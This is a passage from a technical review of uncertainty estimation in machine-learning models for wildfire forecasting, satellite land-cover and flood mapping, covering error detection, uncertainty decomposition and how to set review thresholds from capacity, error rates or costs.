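| Dropout | No | 0.773 | 0.840 | 0.023 | 0.723 |
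| Dropout | Yes | 0.771 | 0.842 | 0.016 | 0.716 |
| Ensemble | No | 0.777 | 0.852 | 0.019 | 0.794 |
| Ensemble | Yes | 0.777 | 0.854 | 0.022 | 0.785 |
| Bayes by Backpropagation | No | 0.779 | 0.852 | 0.012 | 0.781 |
| Bayes by Backpropagation | Yes | 0.785 | 0.854 | 0.010 | 0.809 |

Adding model uncertainty improves the forecasts only slightly. The Bayes by Backpropagation network that combines it with learned noise finds 82.0% of the fires, against 75.1% for the network with learned noise alone, but its precision is lower, at 0.753 against 0.789. For every 1,000 fires and 2,000 squares without fire, the combined network misses 180 fires and raises 269 false alarms, while the other misses 249 and raises 201, so both make about 450 errors. A fire service would usually accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed fires, but it could get a similar result from an ordinary network by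 lowering the probability at which it calls a square dangerous.

Error detection improves much more. The AUROC rises from 0.658 with data uncertainty alone to 0.809 with both kinds, and most of the gain comes from model uncertainty. Ensembles reach 0.794 with model uncertainty alone, and adding data uncertainty lowers their score to 0.785. Dropout also gets slightly worse, and only Bayes by Backpropagation benefits. The study reports one figure per model, with no spread across training runs, so differences of about 0.01 between models may be chance. The rise from 0.658 to nearly 0.8 is probably too large to be chance.

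When the network models only data uncertainty, the density plot of uncertainty for its wrong forecasts has two peaks. The study estimates that almost half of these forecasts do not get suitably high uncertainty. The network's uncertainty separates correct from wrong forecasts for squares that did not burn but not for squares that did, which is the same weakness as in the Greek data. Dropout also has this weakness on burned squares, and the study describes its plots as worse still, although its AUROC is higher. With ensembles and Bayes by Backpropagation, wrong forecasts have clearly higher uncertainty than correct ones.

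Disagreement between networks can flag a missed fire that a learned noise estimate cannot. A single network may learn to predict with high confidence that cool, damp days are safe, but several networks may still give different predictions for an unusual combination, such as cool air over very dry soil, because the training data contain few examples of it.

The study does not report how well the ordinary network's softmax probability, or the average probability of an ensemble, would have identified errors. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared nineteen uncertainty methods on photographs and found that most came within 0.014 of an ordinary network's AUROC for detecting errors on ImageNet. If the same holds for wildfire prediction, averaging several networks may help mainly because it gives better probabilities, and one minus the highest averaged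 probability could identify errors as well as the variance does.

The probabilities also became better calibrated. The ordinary network was overconfident at every level and had an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.010 for the best combined model, without any adjustment after training. However, calibration was measured on a test set in which a third of the examples are fires. Corrected for the real fire rate, and assuming the examples without fires are otherwise typical, a forecast of 0.9 means a chance of about one in 100,000 that a fire starts in that square on that day. The forecasts can rank places by danger, but they don't give the actual probability of a fire.

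### Discarding uncertain forecasts discards fires

Removing the most uncertain fifth of the forecasts raised the F1 score of the combined Bayes by Backpropagation network by 7.5 percentage points, to about 0.86. Removing 60% raised it to 0.936. The loss fell each time more forecasts were removed for all three methods of estimating model uncertainty, but not with data uncertainty alone.

But the F1 scores of the models with epistemic uncertainty dropped steeply once many predictions had been discarded, because few fires were left. These models give squares that burned higher uncertainty than squares that did not, so discarding the most uncertain predictions removes a disproportionate share of the fires. Suppose the test set has 3,000 squares, of which 1,000 burned, and fires make up a tenth of the 1,200 squares left after discarding 60%. An F1 of 0.936 would then be calculated on squares that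 include only 120 fires, and the other 880 would have been discarded.

The effect of setting aside uncertain forecasts depends on how they are then handled. If people review them, the uncertainty score is useful because it directs reviewers to most of the fires, although no agency could review 60% of the Mediterranean every day. If an automatic system ignores them, the study cautions that it could miss fires in vulnerable areas. The network with only data uncertainty spreads its uncertainty more evenly between squares with and without fires, so its F1 score stays steadier, but it leaves more of its errors among the certain forecasts.

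The researchers attribute the higher uncertainty of fires to the greater variety of conditions in which they occur, and suggest adding more fire examples to the training data. Part of the effect may arise because the predicted probability limits how large the variance can be. Most squares without fire presumably get probabilities near zero, where the variance must also be near zero, while a fire with a predicted probability of 0.7 can have a variance of up to 0.21. Adding more fire examples would test the researchers' explanation, since the uncertainty should then shrink.

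### One to ten days ahead

The study also trained a separate Bayes by Backpropagation network, with learned noise, for each lead time from one to ten days. The ten-day network's input is 45 days of conditions ending ten days before the forecast date. Its AUPRC is only 8% lower than the next-day network's. Average aleatoric uncertainty rises steadily with lead time, while epistemic uncertainty hardly changes.

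This is the study's best evidence that the learned noise and the disagreement among the ten networks respond to different things. Older weather is a weaker predictor of whether the ground will burn, so the same inputs sometimes lead to a fire and sometimes don't, and the learned noise increases. Each network has the same labels and the same amount of training data, so there is little reason for their disagreement to grow.

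The networks receive no weather forecast for the days between the end of the input and the date being predicted. Adding one would presumably remove some of the extra aleatoric uncertainty in the ten-day predictions.

### Evia and Madrid

Two maps show how a forecaster might use the scores. On 2 August 2021, the network predicted high danger with low uncertainty for a fire on the Greek island of Evia that burned about 50,000 hectares. For a fire near Madrid on 14 July 2022 that burned 868 hectares, it predicted fairly low danger near the ignition point, but with high uncertainty. According to the study, the Evia map supports early intervention, while the Madrid map is a reason for caution or further checks.

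Madrid is the more interesting case, because someone looking only at the danger map would have ignored the area. But the researchers chose both examples knowing that a fire had started there. To judge whether the Madrid warning was useful, a forecaster would need to know how many other squares had low danger and high uncertainty that day, and how many fires in 2021 and 2022 started where both were low. The study gives neither number. Papoutsis (2026), a co-author of the Mediterranean study, argues in *AI for wildfire danger forecasting at different spatiotemporal scales* that better accuracy is not enough for operational use and that forecasts need to come with both kinds of uncertainty.

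### Can the two uncertainties be told apart?

The study suggests using the epistemic map to find places where more data might help, which makes sense only if that map differs from the aleatoric one. In the combined Bayes by Backpropagation network, however, the two scores rank the squares in a similar order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.912 (1 would mean identical rankings).

The researchers asked whether the many easy squares, where both scores are near zero, cause this. They recalculated the correlation on subsets chosen by total uncertainty:

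| Forecasts kept | Dropout | Ensemble | Bayes by Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.741 | 0.766 | 0.912 |
| Most uncertain 75% | 0.387 | 0.458 | 0.800 |
| Most uncertain 50% | 0.238 | −0.047 | 0.464 |
| Most uncertain 25% | 0.380 | −0.635 | −0.555 |

The study is inconsistent about which forecasts these are. Its caption and part of its text describe removing the most uncertain forecasts, which would leave the easy ones, but its row labels ("> 25th", "> 50th" and "> 75th" percentile) mean keeping the uncertain ones. The row labels are almost certainly right, because the study concludes that the correlation turns negative "in the most uncertain samples", and its abstract describes the two scores as redundant in easy cases and complementary in hard ones. Neither statement would follow if the last row held the easy forecasts.

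The ceiling on the variance could explain the negative values, which the researchers take as a sign that the models have learned to distinguish the two uncertainties. The two parts add up to the total, which cannot exceed 0.25. If the most uncertain quarter consists of squares with totals between 0.20 and 0.25, a square with an epistemic part of 0.05 has an aleatoric part of at least 0.15, and a square with an epistemic part of 0.15 has an aleatoric part of at most 0.10. The scores would move in opposite directions even if neither measured anything useful. Among the easiest squares, the same ceiling pushes both scores towards zero. Dropout's correlation stays positive in the most uncertain quarter, so the ceiling does not make the correlation negative for every method, but a negative value is still weak evidence that the two scores carry separate information.

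High correlations are common in classification. Mucsányi and colleagues examined twelve methods that produce a spread of probabilities, including dropout, ensembles and learned logit noise. They split entropy instead of variance:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of a set of class probabilities, highest when all classes are equally likely, and $I$ is the mutual information, which measures disagreement between the plausible predictions. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts lay between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method.

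Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is real. Ambiguous photographs are also underrepresented in ImageNet, so a network has both noisier labels and less experience with them. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the ordinary network's uncertainty and a separate measure of how far an image lies from the training images, so they attribute most of the overlap to the formulas used to split the uncertainty. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) goes further, concluding from such results that the two uncertainties cannot be split exactly. Aleatoric estimates were about as good as epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar images, and epistemic estimates were about as good as aleatoric ones at predicting where human annotators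 disagree.

A later benchmark found less overlap between the two uncertainties. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi (2026), took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outputs from known functions with known noise, so they could calculate both true uncertainties. These had an average correlation of 0.42. The estimates from ensembles of neural networks had a correlation of 0.36 and those from dropout 0.50, both close to the true value. But the benchmark covers only regression, where the two uncertainties have no shared upper limit, so the result is weak evidence about fire probabilities.

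Wizgall and colleagues also found that low overlap does not guarantee good estimates. Across 17 methods, the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and the methods with the least excess overlap were not necessarily the most accurate. Even if the two wildfire scores had been unrelated, both could still have been wrong.

### Reducible by what?

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be the part that more data could reduce, but the formulas do not refer to data. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that the algebraic form of disagreement between models does not justify calling it reducible, and that the claim is meaningful only once someone states which resource would change. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes measuring how much the uncertainty is expected to fall with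 specified new data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts that the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty usually depends on the chosen model, but makes an exception for radioactive decay, where physical law makes the randomness irreducible.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample to the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data can reduce. All training data come from one place, where the labels are coin tosses. In a second place, a hidden switch sets every label. The training data contain no information about the switch, so adding more of the same data never reduces uncertainty about the second place, though a single observation there removes it completely. Under the standard formula, this uncertainty counts as epistemic.

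The Mediterranean data have a similar gap. Their low-danger examples all come from places at least 62 km from a known ignition point, so they never include an unburned hillside next to a fire. A forecaster comparing neighbouring hillsides needs such examples. Collecting more data under the same rule would not provide them, but changing the rule might.

Young also proves that an ensemble's disagreement can reflect how its networks were trained instead of their epistemic uncertainty. In one case, the disagreement shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive. In another, the disagreement is leftover noise from the random starting weights, and a training setting determines its scale. This fits the wildfire study's observation that the range of uncertainty differs from model to model, so a value that is high for an ensemble may be low for Bayes by Backpropagation.

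Researchers who defend the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty have tried building it into the network. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each uncertainty its own parameters and training target. The epistemic part is trained on prediction error, and the aleatoric part on lasting ambiguity in the labels. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two uncertainties on five benchmarks without making predictions worse. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that its epistemic score follows the model's errors, while its aleatoric score follows disagreement between people, but only on datasets that record such disagreement.

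That condition is a problem for wildfires because each hillside has only one outcome on a given day, burned or not burned, whereas ten experts can vote on whether a patch of land is a park or a suburb. The Mediterranean networks also compute both scores from the same grid of probabilities, even though the randomness in the grid has two sources, so they lack the separation that these designs rely on.

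How much this matters depends on what the estimate is used for. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows that common tests of epistemic uncertainty give different answers about which method is best, and recommends that researchers state the task an estimate is meant for. Flagging bad forecasts means finding errors, and the AUROC of 0.809 for this task is based on total uncertainty, so it holds whatever the two parts mean. Using the epistemic map to decide where to gather more fire records would need a separate test. Researchers could add the new records, retrain the networks and check whether uncertainty fell in the places the map had marked.

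## Uncertainty maps: flagging pixels and flagging whole images

The wildfire networks return one forecast and one uncertainty score per square kilometre. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so a tile of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 uncertainty scores. An agency can apply a threshold to each score, or first combine the scores into one for a field, a tile or a whole satellite scene. The same network can do badly at one of these scales and well at another.

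### Pixels that go wrong together

A network that mistakes a field of winter barley for wheat usually gets most of the field wrong, because the pixels in it look much the same. A field of 20 by 20 pixels can then add up to 400 wrong pixels to the test results, although a farm inspector would count one mistake. A test set with millions of pixels may therefore contain only a few thousand separate errors, so an AUROC computed from the pixels is less precise than it would be if they were independent. The uncertainty scores within a field also tend to be similar, so a threshold flags nearly all of the field or almost none of it.

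The outermost ring of that field has 76 pixels, 19% of the total. Errors there are different because networks are often uncertain as well as wrong at boundaries, as at the edges of the Hokkaido landslides. Flagging edges therefore catches many errors and improves the pixel-by-pixel measures, but it does little for a reviewer, who already knows that field edges are blurred and wants to find the barley.

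### Drawing whole maps

Kendall and Gal's logit noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it poorly represents errors that occur together. Suppose 100 pixels of low meadow each have a 50% chance of being under water, and the meadow floods either completely or not at all. Independent draws produce a speckled meadow with about 50 wet pixels, give or take 5, when the true number is either 0 or 100.

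Monteiro, Pawlowski and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Segmentation Networks*, instead draw the logits of the whole map at once from a single normal distribution:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x),\,\Sigma(x)\big),\qquad \Sigma = PP^{\top}+D$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the noise in each logit varies with the noise in every other. A 128-by-128 tile with 18 classes has 294,912 logits, so the full matrix would have 87 billion entries. The network therefore predicts a diagonal matrix $D$ and a thin matrix $P$ with one row per logit and only $R$ columns, often 10. One draw is

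$$z=\mu+Pa+D^{1/2}b$$

where $a$ contains $R$ random numbers that all pixels share and $b$ contains one random number per logit. Each column of $P$ is a pattern covering the whole tile. If one column has high values for "water" across the meadow, a positive random number floods the meadow in that draw and a negative one dries it out. As with independent noise, extra draws cost little.

The training loss depends on the probability of the entire label map, averaged over $M$ draws:

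$$\ell=-\log\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_i p\big(y_i\,|\,z_i^{(m)}\big)$$

This gives training a reason to learn correlated noise. When noise is independent, a noisy logit and a less extreme probability fit the labels equally well, as in the example of the two landslide pixels. Monteiro and colleagues show the difference on a line of 21 pixels whose middle seven are either all on or all off, with equal chance. The model with independent noise found the uncertain pixels, but its draws were speckled and its log-likelihood was −4.87, about what seven separate coin tosses would give (−4.85). The model with correlated noise reached −0.93, close to the −0.69 of a single toss.

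The same thing happened with their medical data. On lung scans that four radiologists had outlined, the independent noise almost vanished during training. Two draws for the same scan differed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.40 to 0.61 for correlated noise and 0.40 for the radiologists. On brain scans, whole structures were present in some draws and missing from others, and on average 26% of the draws matched the expert's outline better than the network's main prediction did.

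De Sousa Ribeiro, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks*, note that ten patterns are few for so many pixels. They prove that the effective number of patterns in the resulting maps grows more slowly than $R$, so each added column helps less. Training can also be unstable and often works only if the mean is trained first. Their replacement passes independent noise through a small second network that creates the links between pixels. It performed better than the original on medical benchmarks, but the satellite comparison below uses the original design.

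### Crops in France and forests everywhere

Rey and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ordinary networks, ensembles and stochastic segmentation networks on two datasets of Sentinel-2 images. PASTIS has 2,433 image series from France, each with up to 61 observations over about a year, and reliable labels for 18 crop classes. ForTy has about 200,000 samples from around the world and separates natural forest, planted forest and tree crops, along with other land cover. Its labels come from more than 20 public sources and vary in quality. Tiles in both datasets are 1.28 km on a side.

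The PASTIS experiments used three architectures. UNET3D is purely convolutional and builds its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. U-TAE is mainly convolutional but weighs the dates in the series against each other. TSViT is a transformer, which cuts the images into small patches and can relate any patch to any other. Each architecture was tested as a single network, an ensemble of five and a stochastic network with $R=10$. The table gives the mean intersection over union (IoU). For each class, IoU is the number of pixels that both the map and the labels assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it.

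| Architecture | Single network | Stochastic network | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSViT | 64.8% | 65.4% | 66.2% |
| U-TAE | 62.1% | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| UNET3D | 64.3% | 64.0% | 65.6% |

Ensembles made the best maps with every architecture, and also on ForTy, where Rey and colleagues used only TSViT. Their best ensemble on ForTy reached 68.5%, against 67.1% for the stochastic network and 66.0% for the single network. They tuned most settings on the single networks and reused them for the others, which if anything favours the single networks.

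### The wrong pixels are hard to find

Rey and colleagues tested the flags with what they call an uncertainty-error precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall for finding wrong pixels. They describe the performance of common methods on this test as limited.

Architecture mattered far more than the uncertainty method. TSViT was clearly ahead with every kind of model and every score. More accurate maps alone can't explain its lead, because UNET3D's maps were nearly as accurate. The lead is probably real, since the comparison slightly disadvantages networks with fewer errors, which start from a lower precision.

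One minus the highest probability was a better indicator of errors than entropy, though the gap was small with TSViT. This is because entropy also rises with the number of alternatives. For example, a pixel with a probability of 0.60 for wheat and 0.40 for barley has an entropy of 0.67. A pixel with 0.65 for wheat and the remaining 0.35 spread evenly over 17 other crops has an entropy of 1.64, even though its prediction is more likely to be right.

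The scores that need a special model did worst. For ensembles, the score was the variance of the class probabilities across the five networks. It is zero if all five give a class a probability of 0.5, the same weakness as in the wildfire scores. For stochastic networks, Rey and colleagues drew 16 maps and measured how often a pixel's class changed between them. If 12 maps show wheat and 4 show barley, the score is $1-(0.75^2+0.25^2)$, or 0.375. But if the noise never changes the most likely class, the score is zero whether that class has a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

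On PASTIS, the single and stochastic TSViT networks did best when scored by the highest probability, with the ensembles close behind. On ForTy, the single network was slightly ahead of everything else. The four-task study left out this comparison, in which the learned noise gave no clear advantage over a score that any classifier provides. The comparison covers only land cover, so it doesn't settle the question for volcanoes or landslides, but it is a reason to require evidence that more elaborate scores work better.

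Ensembles make better maps but do not flag errors any better, probably because averaging corrects the pixels on which the five networks disagree and leaves the errors they share, which are harder to flag.

Ensembles do perform best when a user drops uncertain pixels from the map. Rey and colleagues recomputed precision and recall for the crop classes while leaving out pixels above each uncertainty threshold. Dropped pixels still count against recall, so the scores depend on the accuracy of the map as well as the quality of the flags. Ensembles that average probabilities came first. The stochastic network came second with about 1% more parameters than a single network, while the ensemble had five times as many.

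### Badly mapped images are easier

Rey and colleagues then plotted each image's average score against its mean IoU. The relationship was strong for both the PASTIS test set and 1,600 random ForTy images. UNET3D was comparable to TSViT here, although it had done clearly worse on single pixels.

Averaging uncertainty over a whole image helps because it can show which images contain more errors without identifying the wrong pixels. Suppose a network accurately predicts a 5% chance of error for every pixel in one tile and 30% for every pixel in another. No threshold could pick out the wrong pixels within either tile, because all its pixels have the same predicted chance of error. The averages still predict about 800 errors in the first tile and 4,900 in the second, so a reviewer with time to check only one can choose the second.

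The evidence is a correlation, which doesn't show how many of the worst tiles a team would catch by reviewing the most uncertain tenth. Part of the correlation presumably comes from the landscape, because tiles full of small fields have more edges, which raise the uncertainty and lower the IoU. That is no problem for triage, but reviewers will keep getting tiles from the same kind of countryside.

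### Noise the network has seen before

A flag might also warn that part of an image is damaged. Rey and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to whole fields or to elliptical patches. The noise had the same strength in every spectral band and on every date, measured as a multiple of each band's normal variation. On PASTIS, the noisy fields covered 17.5% of the average image.

Noise of strength 0.25 cut the single TSViT network's mean IoU from 64.8% to 59.8%. Training on images with the same noise brought it back up to 64.3%. This training raised the stochastic network's mean IoU from 59.7% to 65.3%, and stochastic networks generally gained more from noisy training than single ones.

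Entropy was consistently better than the highest probability at finding noisy pixels, although the highest probability was better at finding errors. Entropy worked only when the test noise was much stronger than the training noise. When the test noise was equally strong, noisy pixels scored close to clean ones, and weaker noise was also hard to find, because the network had learned to treat such noise as normal.

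This is reasonable behaviour for a score meant to predict errors, since the retrained network classified most of the noisy fields correctly, but it can mislead anyone using the score to detect faulty sensors. Adding noise to training images is a common way to make a network more robust, and it also makes the score less likely to flag noisy images. Checking incoming images directly would be a safer way to detect sensor faults.

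In examples from ForTy, a noisy patch stood out on the entropy map when it was inside a uniform area, but in a complicated landscape the existing uncertainty hid it. The reported precision is generous because Rey and colleagues leave out clean pixels that the network got wrong with high uncertainty. An operator cannot leave them out, since high uncertainty on a real image could mean either image damage or a network error.

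### Flood maps

Pixel flags may work better for flood mapping than for crop mapping, because flood mapping has only two classes and its errors cluster more along the waterline than crop errors do along field edges. *Accuracy and efficiency of compact foundation models for surface-water mapping during floods* (2026) reports that a fairly small subset of pixels, selected by entropy, contained many of the errors, and recommends using entropy to decide which margins to inspect first.

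The choice of method seems to matter as little for floods as for crops. Ludwig and Hänsch's *Evaluation of Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification Approaches for Flood Detection* (2025) compares methods that estimate a trained network's uncertainty without retraining it. On radar images, "student ensembles", in which extra networks learn to copy the original one, gave the best estimates of model uncertainty, narrowly ahead of Monte Carlo dropout. Ludwig and Hänsch were surprised that nearly all the methods, including the original softmax output, gave similar results. Uncertainty was typically high at class boundaries, on wrong predictions and in regions unlike the training data.

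*FADS-Fusion* (Sobien and Sobien, 2026) measures uncertainty by how much two different networks disagree. The networks map buildings and roads after a flood, and their outputs are merged using Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence from several sources. The uncertainty score is the conflict between the outputs, which in the simplest case is the total weight on contradictory pairs of answers. If one network assigns "flooded" a weight of 0.8 and the other assigns it 0.3, the conflict is $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3$, or 0.62. A discount factor reduces the conflict by reserving some of each network's weight for "don't know".

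On the SpaceNet 8 dataset, fusion raised precision by 12.3% over the baseline network but lowered recall by 15.0%, which is a problem for a rescue team that must not miss a flooded road. Performance fell where conflict was high, but how strongly the two were linked varied by class and location, so a threshold that works for buildings in one town may not work for roads in another. Conflict also fails to flag errors that both networks make. If both give a flooded road a flood score of 0.1, the conflict is only 0.18, and the wrong prediction is treated as certain.

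The model in *Overcoming "Physics Shock" in Earth Observation* predicts flood depth and a variance for each pixel from radar images and a terrain model. Extra loss terms penalise physically implausible water, such as a flood surface with a steep slope, and the variance is meant to weaken these penalties where the radar is noisy. The researchers tested the model on Sen1Floods11, a dataset covering 11 floods on six continents, using places that were not in the training data. Its IoU on the hand-labelled images was 0.628, against 0.472 for the first version, which did not predict variance. But a larger network without variance reached 0.618, and the final model also had a new architecture and another loss term, so the variance may have added little accuracy.

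The predicted variance was highest along broken shorelines, in radar shadow and over wind-roughened water. In a spread-skill diagram of mean squared depth error against predicted variance, the groups of pixels lay almost on a straight line, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 and a slope of 0.85.

That result is weaker evidence for flagging pixels than it looks, because averaging within groups removes the scatter in individual errors. If one group has four times the predicted variance of another, both predictions are exactly right, and the errors are normally distributed, a random pixel from the noisier group will still have a smaller error than one from the other group about 30% of the time.

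More worryingly, the predicted variance may be far too small. After training on all the data, the model had a mean absolute depth error of 0.26 m but a root-mean-square error of 3.28 m, so a few pixels must have been wrong by many metres. The mean squared error was therefore about 10.8 m², whereas the average predicted variance in the study's ensemble analysis was 0.34. These figures may come from different validation images, but if the variance is also in square metres, it is about a thirtieth of the mean squared error, probably because it misses the largest errors.

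The study also found that disagreement among five networks made up only 1.18% of the total variance, and concluded that more training data for this terrain would hardly help. Yet the IoU rose from 0.628 to 0.856 after the researchers added thousands of weakly labelled images. A change in the validation data may explain some of that increase, but the increase is still hard to reconcile with the claim that more data would hardly help.

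### From pixel scores to a flag someone can use

The best unit for a flag depends on where the errors are and what the user will do about them. Pixel flags along the waterline help an analyst correct a flood outline by hand. Someone deciding which of 500 tiles to check needs one score per tile, and Rey's results suggest that such a score would be considerably more reliable. Sometimes the right unit is the whole scene. For example, the method in *Quantifying and communicating uncertainty in SAR based flood mapping* withholds the entire map for inputs unlike the training data.

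The usual way to turn pixel scores into one score for an image is to average them, but this can hide a small uncertain area that a reviewer needs to check. Suppose a tile contains one doubtful landslide of 8 by 8 pixels, each with an uncertainty score of 0.5, and the other 16,320 pixels score 0.01. The tile's average is 0.012, which is lower than the average of a slightly hazy tile without landslides where every pixel scores 0.02. Taking the highest average over any 8-by-8 block instead gives 0.5 for the landslide tile and 0.02 for the hazy one.

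*Better than Average* (Lüth, Karg and Kainmueller, 2026) compared ways of combining scores on ten datasets. Methods that took the spatial pattern of uncertainty into account were better than others at finding both failed segmentations and unfamiliar images. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) describes another weakness of the plain average, a bias towards images with large objects. Remedies include using only the least confident patches and averaging only the scores above a tuned threshold.

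Scoring each object separately avoids much of this bias. Take a square lake 64 pixels wide and a pond 8 pixels wide, with a score of 0.3 on every edge pixel and zero elsewhere. Averaged over a tile, the lake's score is nine times the pond's because it has more shoreline. Averaged over the object, the pond scores 0.13 and the lake 0.02, which better reflects how much of each object is in doubt. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), a study of body scans, computes two such scores for each structure, one for its interior and one for a narrow band around its boundary. For a landslide, a high boundary score alone would suggest a blurred outline, while a high interior score would raise doubt about whether the landslide is there.

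An object that the network misses gets no object score, because there is no outline to average over. *IMPACT-Seg* leaves such structures out of its flagging tests and counts them separately as undetectable failures. These are the worst errors in disaster mapping. To cover a missed landslide, a score has to be computed over an area defined independently of the network's predictions, such as a fixed tile, a stretch of road or a village. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) do this for river forecasts in *Integrating AI-derived SAR Flood Extent Map Uncertainties in Remote Sensing Data Assimilation*. They divide the floodplain into fixed zones and give the forecasting model the wet fraction of each zone, along with its uncertainty. In reanalyses of two floods in 2025, adding these data substantially reduced the errors in water level.

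In principle, stochastic segmentation networks suit such units well. A user can draw a hundred maps, check in each whether water cuts the road, and report the share in which it does. Sampling each pixel independently would give a misleading share, because a few stray wet pixels would fall on a long road in almost every map. Rey and colleagues leave the use of this extra information, and flags for patches of intermediate size, to later work. They recommend setting aside labelled images solely for testing uncertainty, because results varied widely between tasks and datasets. A test of flags for roads has to count errors by road.

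## Choosing the threshold, and using it in new places

Even if an uncertainty score ranks errors well, someone has to pick a threshold before it can be used to flag unreliable predictions. An agency can base the threshold on how much its staff can review, the error rate it will tolerate, or how serious each kind of mistake is. The information for each of these choices comes mostly from past events, which the next event may not resemble.

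### Starting from review capacity

Suppose a flood team receives 500 map tiles a day and can check 50. It sorts the tiles from most to least uncertain and reviews the first 50, so the threshold is the fiftieth tile's score. This method needs no labels or calibration, because only the order of the scores matters. But the team still checks 50 tiles on a dry day when perhaps five are doubtful, and only 50 in a major flood when 200 are.

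A cap on total reviews also doesn't control how many reviews come from each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared two kinds of cap on four small datasets, none from satellites. In one dataset, 8% of the examples were positive. A method that capped total reviews at 30% and treated both kinds of error as equally costly sent 73% of the positives and 27% of the negatives to review. The classifier found only 26% of the remaining positives. With a separate 30% cap for each class, reviewers received 28% of the positives and 29% of the negatives, and the classifier found 83% of the remaining positives.

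If the positives were floods, sending 73% of them to a reviewer would be good, provided that someone did review them. The wildfire study warned about automatic systems that ignore uncertain forecasts, and with the total cap, such a system would ignore 73% of the floods. Separate caps for each class avoid this problem, but a team needs labelled examples to set them because it doesn't know the class of a new tile.

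### Starting from a tolerable error rate

A team can choose the threshold from a discard curve computed on labelled data held back from training. It picks the error rate it will accept and finds the smallest share of predictions it must discard to reach that rate. For the ten hillsides used earlier, discarding the two most uncertain predictions lowers the error rate to 12.5%, which meets a target of 15%, so the threshold goes between the second and third highest uncertainty scores.

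With a target of 13%, two discards are also enough, but the error rate is above the target again after three or four and drops to zero after five. Such jumps are smaller in larger samples, but they don't disappear. Suppose 200 held-out predictions fall below a threshold and ten of them are wrong. The measured error rate is 5%, but its standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 3% or 7%. Searching for the highest coverage that meets the target also makes the measured rate too low on average, because the search tends to pick thresholds where the held-out data happened to contain few errors. The error rate on new data will therefore tend to exceed the target, even if the landscape hasn't changed.

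### Starting from costs

Neither approach distinguishes a missed flood from a false alarm. A cost rule does. Suppose that missing a flooded village costs 20 units, a false alarm costs 1, and a review that always gives the right answer costs 0.5. If the probability of flooding is $p$ and is well calibrated, the expected costs are

$$\text{no alarm: } 20p,\qquad \text{alarm: } 1-p,\qquad \text{review: } 0.5$$

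Staying silent has a lower expected loss than reviewing when $20p<0.5$, that is, when $p$ is below 0.025. Raising the alarm has a lower expected loss than reviewing when $1-p<0.5$, or $p$ above 0.5. Villages with $p$ between these two values go to review.

| Flood probability | No alarm | Alarm | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 | No alarm |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Review |
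| 0.30 | 6.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.60 | 12.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Alarm |
| 0.90 | 18.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Alarm |

In general, if a miss costs $c_M$, a false alarm $c_F$ and a review $c_R$, the review zone runs from $p=c_R/c_M$ to $p=1-c_R/c_F$. Without reviewers, the agency should start raising alarms at $p=1/21$, or about 0.048, where staying silent and raising an alarm both have an expected cost of 0.95. A review saves the most at this same probability, so if a review cost more than 0.95, there would be no review zone. The zone is also narrower when reviewers make mistakes.

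The rule belongs to a family known as Chow's rule, after Chow's 1970 paper. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes whose errors are equally costly. If an error costs 1 and a review costs $c$, the review zone covers predicted probabilities from $c$ to $1-c$, so a review cost of 0.2 gives a zone from 0.2 to 0.8. The zone and the usual uncertainty scores are both centred on 0.5, including a learned variance, whose maximum possible value is highest there. These scores pick the right cases to review when the two errors are equally costly, but not when a miss is twenty times as costly as a false alarm.

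We can compare the cost rule with a symmetric score on 1,000 villages with calibrated probabilities, allowing the same number of reviews under both methods. Villages that the symmetric score does not flag get the more probable answer.

| Villages | Flood probability | Cost rule | Symmetric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.01 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 100 | 0.05 | Review | No alarm |
| 50 | 0.60 | Alarm | Review |
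| 50 | 0.90 | Alarm | Review |
| Expected floods missed | | 8 | 13 |
| Expected false alarms | | 25 | 0 |
| Expected total cost | | 235 | 310 |

With the symmetric score, the team reviews only villages that should have had an alarm anyway. Those reviews prevent 25 false alarms, but the team misses five floods among the villages at 0.05, for a loss of 100. Reviewing those villages too would mean lowering the threshold far enough to include all 200 villages above 0.01.

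The cost rule won't catch every flood. A predicted probability of 0.001 for a flooded village is far below the 0.025 threshold, and the missed fires in the Greek data probably had similarly low probabilities.

### Why the probabilities must be right

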